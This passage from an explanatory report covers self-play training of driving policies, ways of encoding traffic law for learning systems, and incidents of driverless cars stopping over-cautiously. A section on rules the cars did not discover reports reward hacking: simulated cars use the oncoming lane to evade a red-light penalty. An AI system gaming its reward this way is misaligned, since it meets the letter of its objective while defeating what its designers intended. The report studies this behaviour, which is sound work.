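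One way to build a closed-loop simulation is through self-play, where a single policy controls all the road users, so the car practises against copies of itself that react to what it does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how this was done at Apple with a simulator called Gigaflow, which ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The policy learned without any recordings of human drivers.

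The training run took less than ten days and covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving. In one test scenario, the cars were still leaving their lanes and crashing after 100 million steps of training (nearly a year of driving), so nobody could responsibly collect this experience on real roads.

Each simulated road user had its own reward weights. The collision weight ranged from 0 to 3 and the red-light weight from 0 to 1, and the policy received these numbers as inputs. It learned to drive cautiously with some weights and to run red lights with others, and a few cars would drive against traffic. It took turns more aggressively when the comfort weight was low. Engineers can therefore change a trained policy's driving style by giving it different reward weights, without retraining it.

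With the weights set for safe driving, the simulated cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. For comparison, the researchers cite a US average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But the same policy drove all the other cars in their test, also with safe settings, so the result doesn't show that the policy would be safer than a human on a real road.

The researchers had to take special care with red lights because the discount factor, 0.999 for each 0.3-second step, reduced the value of points earned later. If a car expects to earn 3 more points on its journey, waiting ten seconds lowers their value by about 0.1 points, and waiting two minutes lowers it by about 1 point, which is as much as the largest penalty for running a red light. A car with a smaller penalty would score higher by running the light than by waiting two minutes.

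To prevent this, the researchers kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training. They also gave the cars a small penalty for each moment they were moving, which made them more willing to wait. In later tests, the cars stopped at much longer red lights too. The researchers attributed this to the policy reacting to what is in front of it.

### Rules the cars didn't discover

Sisask and colleagues also used self-play, and some of their cars learned to get around the red-light penalty. The simulator penalised a car for crossing a line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so these cars moved into the oncoming lane and drove through. This is reward hacking, in which a policy collects reward in a way its designers didn't intend.

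Reward hacking accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the team reviewed in the CARLA simulator. In the rest, the car had usually crossed the line before the light turned red, which CARLA counted as a violation but the training simulator didn't. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction itself on red. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' cars had rarely run red lights in CARLA, though their reward seems to have been very similar.

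The Tartu cars were not penalised for failing to give way, and they learned to avoid each other without learning who had priority. In 63 tests, one car approached a junction or roundabout on the main road while another approached from a side road with a give-way line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the tests. Hiding the line from the cars changed the result in only one test.

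The cars did no better with pedestrians, stopping for someone waiting at a crossing in only 39% of tests, although the Highway Code advises drivers to give way. Some norms are also hard to turn into a reward. Sisask and colleagues haven't found a general way to calculate whether a car has given way at a line, and they suggest learning this from human driving instead.

In CARLA, some of the cars also froze. A car would pull out to pass the vehicle in front, meet another coming the other way and stop. The oncoming vehicle would stop too, and neither moved out of the way. The researchers say their policy relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate.

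### When simulated people react differently

Waymo considers closed-loop simulation essential, partly because it makes reinforcement learning possible. The company has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation. It compares replaying recorded traffic to stepping into a video, because the other vehicles move but don't react to the car.

Simulated road users need to react realistically. If simulated drivers always brake when the self-driving car pulls out in front of them, it can learn that a tiny gap is safe. If they never brake, it can learn to wait for gaps much larger than human drivers need. Unrealistic reactions can therefore make the car too assertive or too cautious, even when the engineers have chosen sensible weights.

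In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained cars by self-play, giving them 1 point for reaching their destination and taking 1 point away for hitting something or leaving the road. They point out that a car could succeed under this reward by driving backwards or on the wrong side of the road. After training, the cars collided in 1.0% of tests with copies of themselves and in 2.7% of tests with replayed human traffic, where they were at fault in 2.1% and sometimes pushed through narrow gaps.

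The researchers then trained a second policy to imitate 30 minutes of human driving, and penalised the self-play policy for departing from it. At-fault collisions with the replayed traffic fell to 0.7%, and in an example where the original policy had pushed through a gap, the new one waited. Using 30 hours of human driving didn't reduce these collisions further. A policy trained mainly by imitation, on 52 days of recordings, was at fault in 1.6% of tests.

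These results are encouraging for learning driving norms from a little data. But the tests only replayed human traffic, so they can't show how people would have responded to either policy. *SPACeR* (2025) takes a related approach, using a large model of human driving to reward the car for behaving like a person during self-play.

A policy also has to work with real sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave theirs the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so it never had to find a cyclist in a camera image. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a way to train policies on simulated camera images. After some adaptation, these policies performed well on benchmarks with real images. Delavari and colleagues still list the move from simulation to real roads among the field's open problems, along with safety guarantees.

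In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator it built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates realistic images for the car's cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. In one demonstration, the simulation begins with a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way, then switches to generated images as the Waymo car takes evasive action.

A Waymo spokeswoman quoted in TTNews's report on the launch said the company can now explore situations its fleet has never observed. This helps prepare a car for rare dangers, but Waymo has no recordings of its own from those situations to check whether real people would react as the simulated ones do.

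## How are written rules built into a system that learns?

To make a learning system obey traffic law, engineers have to translate the law into something a computer can check. The simulated cars in Tartu learned to get past a red light by using the oncoming lane because the program checked a line in only one lane. A human driver would have understood that the light applied to the whole road. Engineers can use the translated law to penalise violations during training, to plan the car's path, or as a final check on the plan.

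### Why traffic law is hard to code

In *Smart automotive technology adherence to the law*, McLachlan, Neil and colleagues compare the rules for carmakers with the rules for drivers. A directive on brakes specifies in detail what the manufacturer must build, so it is fairly easy to turn into code. The law for drivers uses vague terms such as "reasonable care and attention", which lets courts apply it to situations nobody foresaw. The manufacturer of an ordinary car must supply good brakes and the driver must decide when to use them, but the maker of a self-driving car must do both.

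Some rules are also written for human drivers. Under Rule 161 of the Highway Code, drivers should use all their mirrors effectively, but a self-driving car with sensors facing backwards may not need mirrors. Drivers must also make sure children are wearing seat belts. McLachlan and colleagues point out that lawmakers will have to decide who has this duty when there is no driver.

Even a precise rule leaves a lot out. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, discuss a German rule that drivers must not use the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with a solid white line. The rule omits that the road has a lane in each direction and that the line runs between them, because people already know this. A programmer who forgot that the line runs between the lanes might ban overtaking on every road with a solid white line along its edge.

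Rules can also conflict. In the United States, drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line, which separates opposing traffic, but they also aren't supposed to obstruct traffic. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, gave the Wall Street Journal the example of a delivery truck that stops and blocks the lane (Bindley, 2025). A car behind it can't follow both rules. A human would go around the truck, Ludwick said, and Waymo's cars, which the company has been making more assertive, now do the same.

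The British equivalent of the American double yellow line is a double white line. Under Rule 129 of the Highway Code, drivers may cross a solid white line, if necessary and if the road is clear, to pass a stationary vehicle or overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less. An engineer can code these exceptions, but the car still has to tell a parked van from one waiting in a queue at traffic lights.

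### Translating rules into logic

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined". They translated rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how events follow each other, and tried them on a public dataset. In this language, a simple rule for red lights would be:

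G(red → (¬enter U green))

G means "at every moment", → means "if this, then that", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The full formula therefore means that at every moment, if the light is red, the car does not enter the junction until the light is green.

A rule that a car must wait at a red light until it turns green fails if the light is broken. In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the light to turn green eventually, so if it is stuck on red, the car breaks the rule whatever it does. Engineers can use a weaker "until" without this requirement, but a car that follows the new rule will wait at the broken light forever. Engineers therefore have to add an exception for broken lights and define how long a light must stay red before the car treats it as broken.

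Other versions of temporal logic can include time limits or measure how well a car complies. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of these methods, calls this measure robustness. For a 30 mph limit, robustness could be 30 minus the car's highest speed on the drive. A car that reached 28 mph would score +2, and one that reached 36 mph would score −6. Engineers can use this score in a reward so that training penalises a large violation more than a small one.

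Some vague terms in driving rules need a lawyer to interpret them. In a project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), a carmaker, a law firm and a software company helped to formalise 111 German rules for highway driving. The team then ran the rules as observers, programs that check whether simulated traffic follows them.

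The team gave many vague terms two definitions, one necessary and one sufficient. For "heavy traffic", the necessary definition might be at least 10 vehicles within 200 metres, and the sufficient one at least 30. Traffic is then definitely not heavy with 5 vehicles and definitely heavy with 40, but the observer can't classify it with 20. Leaving such cases undecided reflects the vague wording more accurately than choosing a single cut-off and treating it as the law.

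Once rules are in a formal language, a computer can check them for conflicts. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and permitted moves with clocks attached, and running several together. If one automaton forbids crossing the line and another forbids stopping in the road, a blocked lane leaves the car with no permitted move. Engineers would then learn of the conflict before a car encountered it in traffic, but they would still have to decide which rule should take priority.

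Translating rules into code by hand takes experts a lot of time, so Zin and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. They gave GPT-4.1 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line and asked it to write each one in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The model translated 12 rules correctly when given 19 worked examples, and 11 when the rules were in simplified, more regular English.

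The researchers' own method got 15 right. It made the model identify who was doing what, describe the road scene with its unstated facts, and only then write the code. For the German overtaking rule, the result was roughly:

overtaking is prohibited if the driver and the vehicle ahead are in the same lane, the next lane is for oncoming traffic, a solid white line separates the two lanes, and the driver uses the oncoming lane to overtake

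An improvement of three rules out of 20, all about the same road marking, is weak evidence that the method is better. Five of the 20 translations were still wrong. A mistranslated rule can run without an error message, so somebody who knows the law has to check every translation.

### Ranking rules that conflict

The company nuTonomy, which tested self-driving taxis in Singapore, handled conflicts between rules by ranking them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that scores how badly a possible outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority.

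The scores matter because a car sometimes has to break a rule, and it should then break it as little as possible. Engineers have to choose how to score speeding, because a speed limit doesn't specify a method. For a limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the largest excess. If a car can either drive at 55 km/h for three seconds or at 50 km/h for four, scoring only the time gives 3 and 4, so the faster option is better. Multiplying by the excess gives 30 and 20, so the slower option is better.

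With a complete ranking of the rules, the car compares two paths on the most important rule and moves down to the next rule only if they tie. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the car won't accept even a small added risk of collision in exchange for more progress. The weighted rewards used in reinforcement learning allow that trade if the gain in progress is large enough.

Censi and colleagues give the example of an obstacle in the car's lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the line to leave more room. They rank getting past the obstacle above both staying in the lane and leaving enough room, so the car doesn't stop. It crosses the line if leaving room ranks above staying in the lane, and squeezes past if the order is reversed.

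Under the same ranking, a car would drive around Ludwick's delivery truck. But engineers still have to define "blocked", since a truck that will leave in ten seconds hardly justifies driving on the wrong side of the road. Strict ranking can also give too much weight to tiny differences. One of nuTonomy's rules scored how far the car fell short of a chosen clearance. If this rule ranks above keeping to the lane, the car will cross the line even when it is only one centimetre short.

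Rulebooks can include learning. The car could learn how much clearance to leave from recordings of local drivers, and so adapt to local norms, while the safety rules stay fixed and keep the highest priority. Censi and colleagues argue that even misleading data then can't make the car unsafe, but this is true only if the fixed rules cover the danger and the sensors detect it.

A ranking can also put avoiding blame ahead of reducing harm. In one experiment, researchers tested a car's planning software with two vehicles that suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the software swerved into the opposite lane, which gave the car more distance to slow down before the collision. When collisions that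 were the car's fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and crashed at a higher speed into the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road.

The system that nuTonomy used on its cars had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

### A formula for a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is an attempt to define careful driving mathematically. Researchers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS starts from rules such as "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken". It doesn't depend on how a car makes its decisions, so engineers can apply it to a learned policy.

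For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is:

d = [v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)]₊

- d is the distance from the front of the following car to the back of the leading car
- v_r is the speed of the following car
- v_f is the speed of the leading car
- ρ is the following car's response time
- a is the most it might accelerate during that time
- b_r is the least it will brake afterwards
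- b_f is the hardest the leading car is assumed to brake
- [ ]₊ means that a negative answer counts as zero

The formula describes a bad but plausible case in which the leading car brakes hard and the following car speeds up before responding. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from its new, higher speed. The last term is subtracted because the leading car also moves forward as it stops.

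Suppose both cars are travelling at 13.4 m/s (30 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and possible acceleration of 2 m/s². The following car will brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the leading car at no more than 8 m/s². The distance is then:

6.7 + 0.25 + 25.92 − 11.22 = 21.65 metres

If the following car will brake at 6 m/s² or more, the third term falls to 17.28 and the safe distance to about 13.0 metres. A car 15 metres behind another is then about 2 metres farther back than it needs to be, but it is too close under the previous setting. For comparison, a two-second gap at this speed is 26.8 metres.

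If the distance becomes unsafe, the car may take up to its response time to react, and must then brake at b_r or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the one in front, provided that the leading car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. Choosing a very high b_f would make this assumption safer. At the extreme, the car would assume that every vehicle ahead could stop instantly, and in this example would stay 32.9 metres back.

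The settings therefore control how cautious the car is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think regulators should choose them, because the settings determine what each driver is allowed to assume about everyone else. They also warn against defining care too strictly. They argue that a car that changed lanes only when nobody else would need to adjust their speed would be over-cautious in most societies and would block traffic.

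Tennant and colleagues are more sceptical. They say RSS leaves little room to adapt to local habits, and its definitions could affect who is blamed for a crash. If a human driver was following more closely than the formula allows, a company could use this as evidence of fault, even if the driver had never heard of the formula.

### Having a language model read the rules

Another approach is to give the system the rules in ordinary language. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in an interview published by SoftBank, which has invested in the company, that Wayve's AI "literally reads the PDF document" of the government's road code. It also learns from texts on subjects such as science and ethics.

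A car trained on the Highway Code may not obey it, just as many human drivers speed despite having had to learn the Code. A language model trained on a text learns to predict its words, and may then be able to answer questions about giving way at a zebra crossing. Whether the car gives way depends on how the training connects this knowledge to the steering and brakes, which Kendall doesn't explain in the interview. A better test would be to show the car the same simulated street with a 30 mph sign and then a 20 mph sign, and check whether it drives more slowly the second time.

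A model can also learn outdated rules. One trained on a 2021 copy of the Highway Code would miss the hierarchy of road users introduced in January 2022. One solution is to have the system look up the current rules as it drives. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes a design in which a language model receives the relevant rules, separates legal requirements from safety advice, and judges possible actions against both.

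The difficulty is finding the relevant rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a language model which of 227 labels, such as "T-intersection", applied to each. The table shows how many of the correct labels each method found, and how many of the labels it chose were correct.

| Method | Correct labels found | Chosen labels that were correct |
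|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 96% | 19% |
| Fine-tuning it on labelled provisions | 39% | 87% |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 95% | 76% |

When prompted directly, the model often added labels for things that tend to occur together. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, it might add "intersection" or "crosswalk" even if the provision covered neither. A car using these labels would follow many rules that didn't apply and could become over-cautious. The fine-tuned model, which had been trained further on labelled examples, missed most of the labels, so a car using it could break the law without warning.

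Jian and colleagues' method trains a short set of extra inputs for each label, which helps the model tell similar labels apart. Even with the best of the three methods, about a quarter of the chosen labels were wrong. All three used Qwen3-8B, a small model, and larger models may well do better.

### Checking the plan

Jian and colleagues also installed their system in a car, where it monitored the car's compliance with traffic law in real time during field tests. Engineers can use a monitor like this to detect when a learned policy breaks the law, but the system has to check the policy's plan before the car carries it out to prevent the violation.

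Waymo applies written rules through a separate validation layer on board the car. The main system proposes a path, and the layer checks it against traffic law and hard physical limits, as a backstop against paths that would break a limit or risk a collision. Waymo considers such a layer essential because the decisions of a purely end-to-end network are hard to understand.

The validation layer is itself an AI system, which uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. This may help it handle exceptions, such as crossing a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. A simple ban on crossing the line would leave the car stuck. But an AI checker can also make mistakes, and Waymo's description of the layer doesn't include an error rate.

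Even rare errors would matter because the layer checks every proposed path. If it checked ten paths a second and wrongly rejected one in 100,000, the car would have a false alarm about every three hours of driving. If each false alarm made the car brake needlessly, the layer itself would cause over-cautious driving. Making the layer more lenient would reduce false alarms but let more bad paths through.

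### The dispute over explicit rules

Chris Urmson, who runs the self-driving truck company Aurora, argues that engineers should code the clearest rules directly. In *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (Urmson, 2024), he says that a purely end-to-end system will copy the human habit of rolling through stop signs. He says its engineers will then add code to make it stop, and more code for each new bad habit, until nobody can maintain the result. Aurora instead codes hard rules, such as stopping at red lights, as invariants that the system must always follow. The system learns everything else from expert drivers.

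Kendall argues the opposite in the SoftBank interview. He says systems with hand-coded rules are extremely expensive and can't handle all the unusual things that happen on the road, because driving is "not rule driven". Waymo also prefers to let data determine what is relevant "rather than brittle human priors", meaning assumptions that engineers build in, which fail in unexpected situations.

A crash in Arizona in 2017 illustrates both positions. An Uber test car drove through a junction at 38 mph in a 40 mph zone, although stationary traffic in the other lanes blocked its view, and hit a car turning across its path. The police blamed the other driver, but an analyst said Uber's car should have slowed down. Welsh notes in *How do you teach a driverless car to drive?* that in a system with explicit rules, engineers could look for a line of code about blocked views, but they couldn't do this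 in a neural network. Kendall's side could reply that such a line helps only if somebody thought of the problem before the crash.

Urmson's own example, a car that always stops at red lights, also needs an exception for broken ones. But he doesn't want to code everything. He says a purely logical approach is "bound to fail", and that no simple set of rules can tell a car whether to take a small gap when changing lanes on a freeway. Waymo trains large models on data but still checks their plans against the law. All three companies have a commercial interest in presenting their own design as the right one.

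Explicit rules make the most sense where the law is clear and many people break it, as with stop signs and speed limits, because more data from human drivers will contain more of the same violations. Learning has a clear advantage for merging and turning across traffic, because the law gives little detail that could be coded as rules.

### A digital highway code

If each company codes the law separately, each will have to decide what the exceptions are. In 2019, researchers working with a self-driving car company called for a "Digital Highway Code", a public, complete and machine-readable set of traffic laws and conventions. Tennant and colleagues explain that the code would specify when a car may mount the pavement, go through a defective traffic light or cross the centre line to get past an obstruction. It could also make exact minimum distances for following and passing enforceable.

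They worry, however, that a digital code would make flexible rules rigid and the same everywhere. Rule 129 shows how this could happen. On a long road with a solid white line, a cyclist doing 12 mph is slightly too fast for a car to legally cross the line and overtake. Some human drivers would pass anyway if the road was clear, and the police might ignore it. A car that followed the rule exactly would stay behind the cyclist while a queue grew behind it. If the digital code allowed the car to pass, the government would be openly permitting something that is illegal for human drivers.

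For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experts about a similar case. A self-driving car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the law. The researchers concluded that a car should be able to depart from a rule in limited ways when there is a good reason, such as when following it strictly would undermine important values. But 12 of the 18 experts were academics, and people who cycle on such roads might give different answers.

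A rule that allows a car to cross a double yellow line as an exception has to specify when the car must return, as well as when it may cross. The Washington Times (2024) reported in April that a Waymo taxi in San Francisco had crossed a double yellow line to pass a group of cyclists and driven on the wrong side for at least a block. Waymo said the car had moved over for the cyclists' safety but stayed there too long.

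Engineers now make many of these decisions by default. Censi and colleagues, who were themselves engineers at nuTonomy, said that engineers shouldn't choose the most important priorities, especially on safety and liability. They wanted national or global regulations, based on public debate, with companies free to settle the details. Tennant and colleagues also want a democratic debate, and point out that the discussion has so far taken place mostly in the specialised language of technical standards.

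There is good reason to treat a self-driving car's decision to cross a line differently from a human driver's. If a company writes a bad exception into its software, every car in its fleet repeats the mistake, whereas a human driver who misjudges an exception does so on one road on one day. Regulators should decide which rules a car may break, for what purpose and how much risk it may impose on other people, but they don't need to approve each manoeuvre in advance. Engineers can work out, within those limits, how far the car should pull out to pass a parked van.

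## When have self-driving cars driven too cautiously, and why?

On 12 November 2015, a police officer in Mountain View, California, noticed traffic backing up behind a car doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. He pulled alongside and saw that it was one of Google's self-driving prototypes. As the Los Angeles Times' *A first for Google’s self-driving car* (2015) reports, a passenger took the controls and pulled over. The officer talked to the people on board about how the car chose its speed and about holding up traffic, but didn't give them a ticket.

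The Mountain View Voice (2015) reported that a prototype self-driving car from Google, whose project later became Waymo, was in the right-hand lane of El Camino Real, a main road. At the car's speed of 24 mph, a mile takes 150 seconds, compared with 103 at the 35 mph limit, so it delayed the drivers behind it by up to 47 seconds a mile. A careful and competent driver would have gone faster there. Google had capped the prototype at 25 mph for safety and because it wanted its cars to feel "friendly and approachable". The low speed was a design choice rather than learned behavior or a malfunction, and the designers could have solved the problem by raising the cap or keeping the car off such roads.

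Nissan made a similar choice for a trial car in Britain, programming it not to overtake cyclists, horse riders or anything else that moved slowly. Reid (2025), in *Nissan's Driverless Car Drives 'Aggressively' But Won't Overtake Cyclists*, describes cycling in front of the car, an electric Leaf with a safety driver, on a 60 mph road near Cranfield. When he braked hard, the car slowed to a crawl behind him. An earlier version had skimmed a cyclist in London in 2017. The new car's software could overtake, but the team didn't want it to use the oncoming lane, so the safety driver took over each time.

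The same car accelerated briskly to 60 mph when the road ahead was clear, so it was over-cautious only in one manoeuvre. The rule makes sense in a trial with a safety driver. Without one, the car would have to follow a cyclist doing 12 mph for as long as they shared the road. Three miles would take 15 minutes instead of three minutes at 60 mph, and drivers behind might not wait that long. An Audi driver overtook both Reid and the Leaf at speed, the kind of risk that makes DVSA wary of hesitation.

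### Cars that stop and wait for help

Engineers generally program self-driving cars to stop when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025). One stopped car on a quiet street does little harm, but many can stop at once because all the cars in a fleet run the same software and rely on the same remote staff.

In 2022, driverless taxis run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped in traffic in San Francisco. Wired's *Cruise's Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022) describes a driver who pulled up behind two Cruise cars at a traffic light around midnight on 28 June, with a third in the next lane. When the light turned green, none of the three moved. Nearly 60 cars stopped working over 90 minutes that night after losing contact with a company server, according to internal messages seen by Wired and quoted by SFist (2022), a local news site. Cruise had also lost contact with its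 entire fleet for 20 minutes on 18 May.

As many as 20 Cruise cars stood at one corner for about two hours until staff came and moved them, according to an eyewitness in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022). A technical fault had stopped them, not a misjudged gap in traffic, so training them on bolder drivers wouldn't have got them moving.

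The next large jam had a more complicated cause. On 11 August 2023, a day after regulators allowed Cruise and Waymo to expand their services in the city, about ten Cruise cars blocked two narrow streets in the North Beach district for about 15 minutes. Cruise first said that crowds at a music festival had overloaded the wireless network, Fortune (2023) reported. Within days it changed its account. According to *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023), a report by the local television station KTVU, Cruise said a pedestrian had deliberately got in the way of one car, which stopped and waited for instructions from a remote adviser. Other Cruise cars queued behind it. The jam lasted because Cruise had designed the car to wait for advice and a slow connection delayed the advisers.

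Waymo's cars also relied on remote help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on, some of them blocking junctions, and that the company suspended its service until the following evening.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a traffic light that has gone dark as a four-way stop, an American junction where all drivers must stop and then take turns. It reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that they sometimes asked a person to confirm that a choice was safe. So many cars asked at once that a backlog built up, and some stood still while they waited for an answer.

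A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They can keep up with 19 a minute, but if 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross more decisively. By Waymo's account, the jam came from a design choice that no longer suited its larger fleet, but a company's first explanation can change, as Cruise's did. In a commentary on the jams, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society asked Waymo to be much more forthcoming about this and other incidents.

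Nobody outside the companies knows how often their cars stop unexpectedly. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) notes that neither Cruise nor Waymo disclosed its count. It also lists about 50 written reports from the fire department that year of driverless cars interfering with its work, some by stopping and some by driving where they shouldn't. By 16 August 2023, San Francisco's transport agency had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars, compared with 48 in the comments it filed in September 2022 (City and County of San Francisco, 2023). More cars and more public attention probably explain some of the increase.

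Complaints continued in 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found driverless cars disrupting emergency responders and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In August, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026) reported that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities and that its cars kept meeting situations they had "no script to handle". If so, the cause is a gap in the design or training rather than a broken part. A larger fleet will also have more incidents even if each car hesitates no more than before.

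### How much harm does stopping do?

A stopped car can endanger people without hitting anything. NHTSA (2022), the American road safety regulator, warned when it opened an investigation into Cruise that other drivers might swerve into oncoming traffic or a cycle lane to get around a stopped car, and that stopped cars might delay emergency vehicles. It closed the investigation in August 2024. NHTSA (2024) reported that none of the stops it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury, and concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car had stopped. These findings are more reassuring about collisions than about emergency delays, because it would be very hard to trace a patient's longer wait for an ambulance to one stopped taxi.

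Sudden braking did more measurable harm. The regulator examined 7,632 occasions when a Cruise car had braked hard, with or without good reason. It found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist. Cruise recalled its software that month. It said a car might brake unexpectedly if it wrongly predicted the path of somebody close behind it, if its sensors became less precise at that short distance, or if it reacted to a risk ahead that wasn't real. Cruise said software updates had reduced these sensing and prediction faults.

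Google's early cars also reacted to dangers that didn't materialize. The Irish Times' *Crashes not the fault of the driverless car, says Google* describes a demonstration in which a car jerked to the right because an oncoming driver was approaching a red light too fast. The driver then stopped in good time, as people who approach lights like that usually do. Fortune (2015) quotes Urmson, who then ran the project, admitting that the cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be".

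None of the companies in these cases blamed a policy that had learned to hesitate, as Codevilla and colleagues' simulated cars did. Google's early cars relied much more on hand-written rules than today's systems do, so they had less opportunity to learn bad habits. Without the companies' records, it is harder to tell whether the newer cars learned to hesitate.

### The freezing robot problem

At a four-way stop, drivers should cross in the order they arrive, and if two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. In a 2009 test, a Google car couldn't get through a four-way stop because it waited for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward to get an advantage. Its engineers had coded the rule correctly, but not the norm that people follow instead.

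*Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, a study by field researchers who worked with engineers on a self-driving car, describes another norm at these junctions, called "piggybacking", which regularly breaks the official order. Cyclists can also make a self-driving car hesitate. In a forum post reported by the cycling site road.cc, a rider described balancing on a stationary bicycle while waiting for a Google car to take its turn. The car started to go, then stopped again when the rider rolled forward an inch.

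A car can get stuck like this even if its code contains no rule about waiting. Many planners first predict where everybody else will go, then look for a path that avoids all of those places. The prediction doesn't account for what the car itself is about to do. The further ahead the planner predicts, the more places each person might be, and on a busy street these places soon cover the whole road. The planner then finds every path unsafe, so the car stops. Engineers call this the freezing robot problem, a name from research on robots moving through dense crowds.

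Suppose 30 pedestrians are near a crossing, and the planner gives each of them a 2% chance of being in the car's way. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one person is in the way is:

1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%

A car should not go at a risk of 45%, but the calculation assumes that people would walk into a moving car. If 999 out of every 1,000 would notice it and stop, the risk is 0.002% for each person and about 0.06% for all 30 together. That is still far too high for driving at speed, but a car moving at walking pace can stop if someone doesn't react.

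More accurate predictions wouldn't solve the problem. If a self-driving car needs a five-second gap to pull out of a side road and cars are passing exactly three seconds apart, it would wait until the traffic thinned out, even if it predicted their paths perfectly. Human drivers get in because another driver slows down to let them in.

This may have happened to a Waymo during the power cut. The Drive, a motoring site, quotes a passenger whose car stopped while crowds crossed at the unlit traffic lights. "I believe the Waymo just didn't know what to do," he said. He may have been right, or the car may just have been waiting for its confirmation.

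### Planning for a response

The remedy is interaction-aware planning, in which the planner predicts how other people will respond to each thing the car might do. An ordinary planner looks for the action a that gives the highest reward R(a, h), where h is a fixed prediction of what the human will do. An interaction-aware planner maximises:

R(a, h(a))

Here h(a) is the human's predicted response to the action a, so the prediction changes with the car's plan.

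For example, a car needs 4.2 seconds to pull into a lane, and a van in that lane is 50 metres back at 30 mph. At a constant speed the van will arrive in 3.7 seconds, so an ordinary planner waits. An interaction-aware planner also predicts what happens if the car signals and begins to move across. If the van's driver slows by 1 m/s every second, the van will take about 4.5 seconds to arrive, and the car has time to pull in.

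The van's driver might not slow down, so the car should begin with a small movement it can still undo, watch the van for half a second, and give up if the van isn't slowing. Without this check, interaction-aware planning can make a car drive too aggressively. It can also make the car freeze in a new way, as some of Sisask and colleagues' cars did when they pulled out to overtake, expecting oncoming vehicles to make room.

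Google programmed its cars to inch forward at four-way stops when it was their turn. Dmitri Dolgov, one of the project's lead engineers, compared the earlier cars to "a cautious student driver or a grandma" in Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015). He wanted the cars to drive in a way other people would understand, because "driving is a social game".

### How much should a car ask of other drivers?

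In the example above, the car saves time and the van's driver loses some. Engineers have to decide how to compare the two. One method uses social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how much weight people give to others' interests compared with their own. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Learn2Drive*, use a standard formula for it:

utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other people's reward

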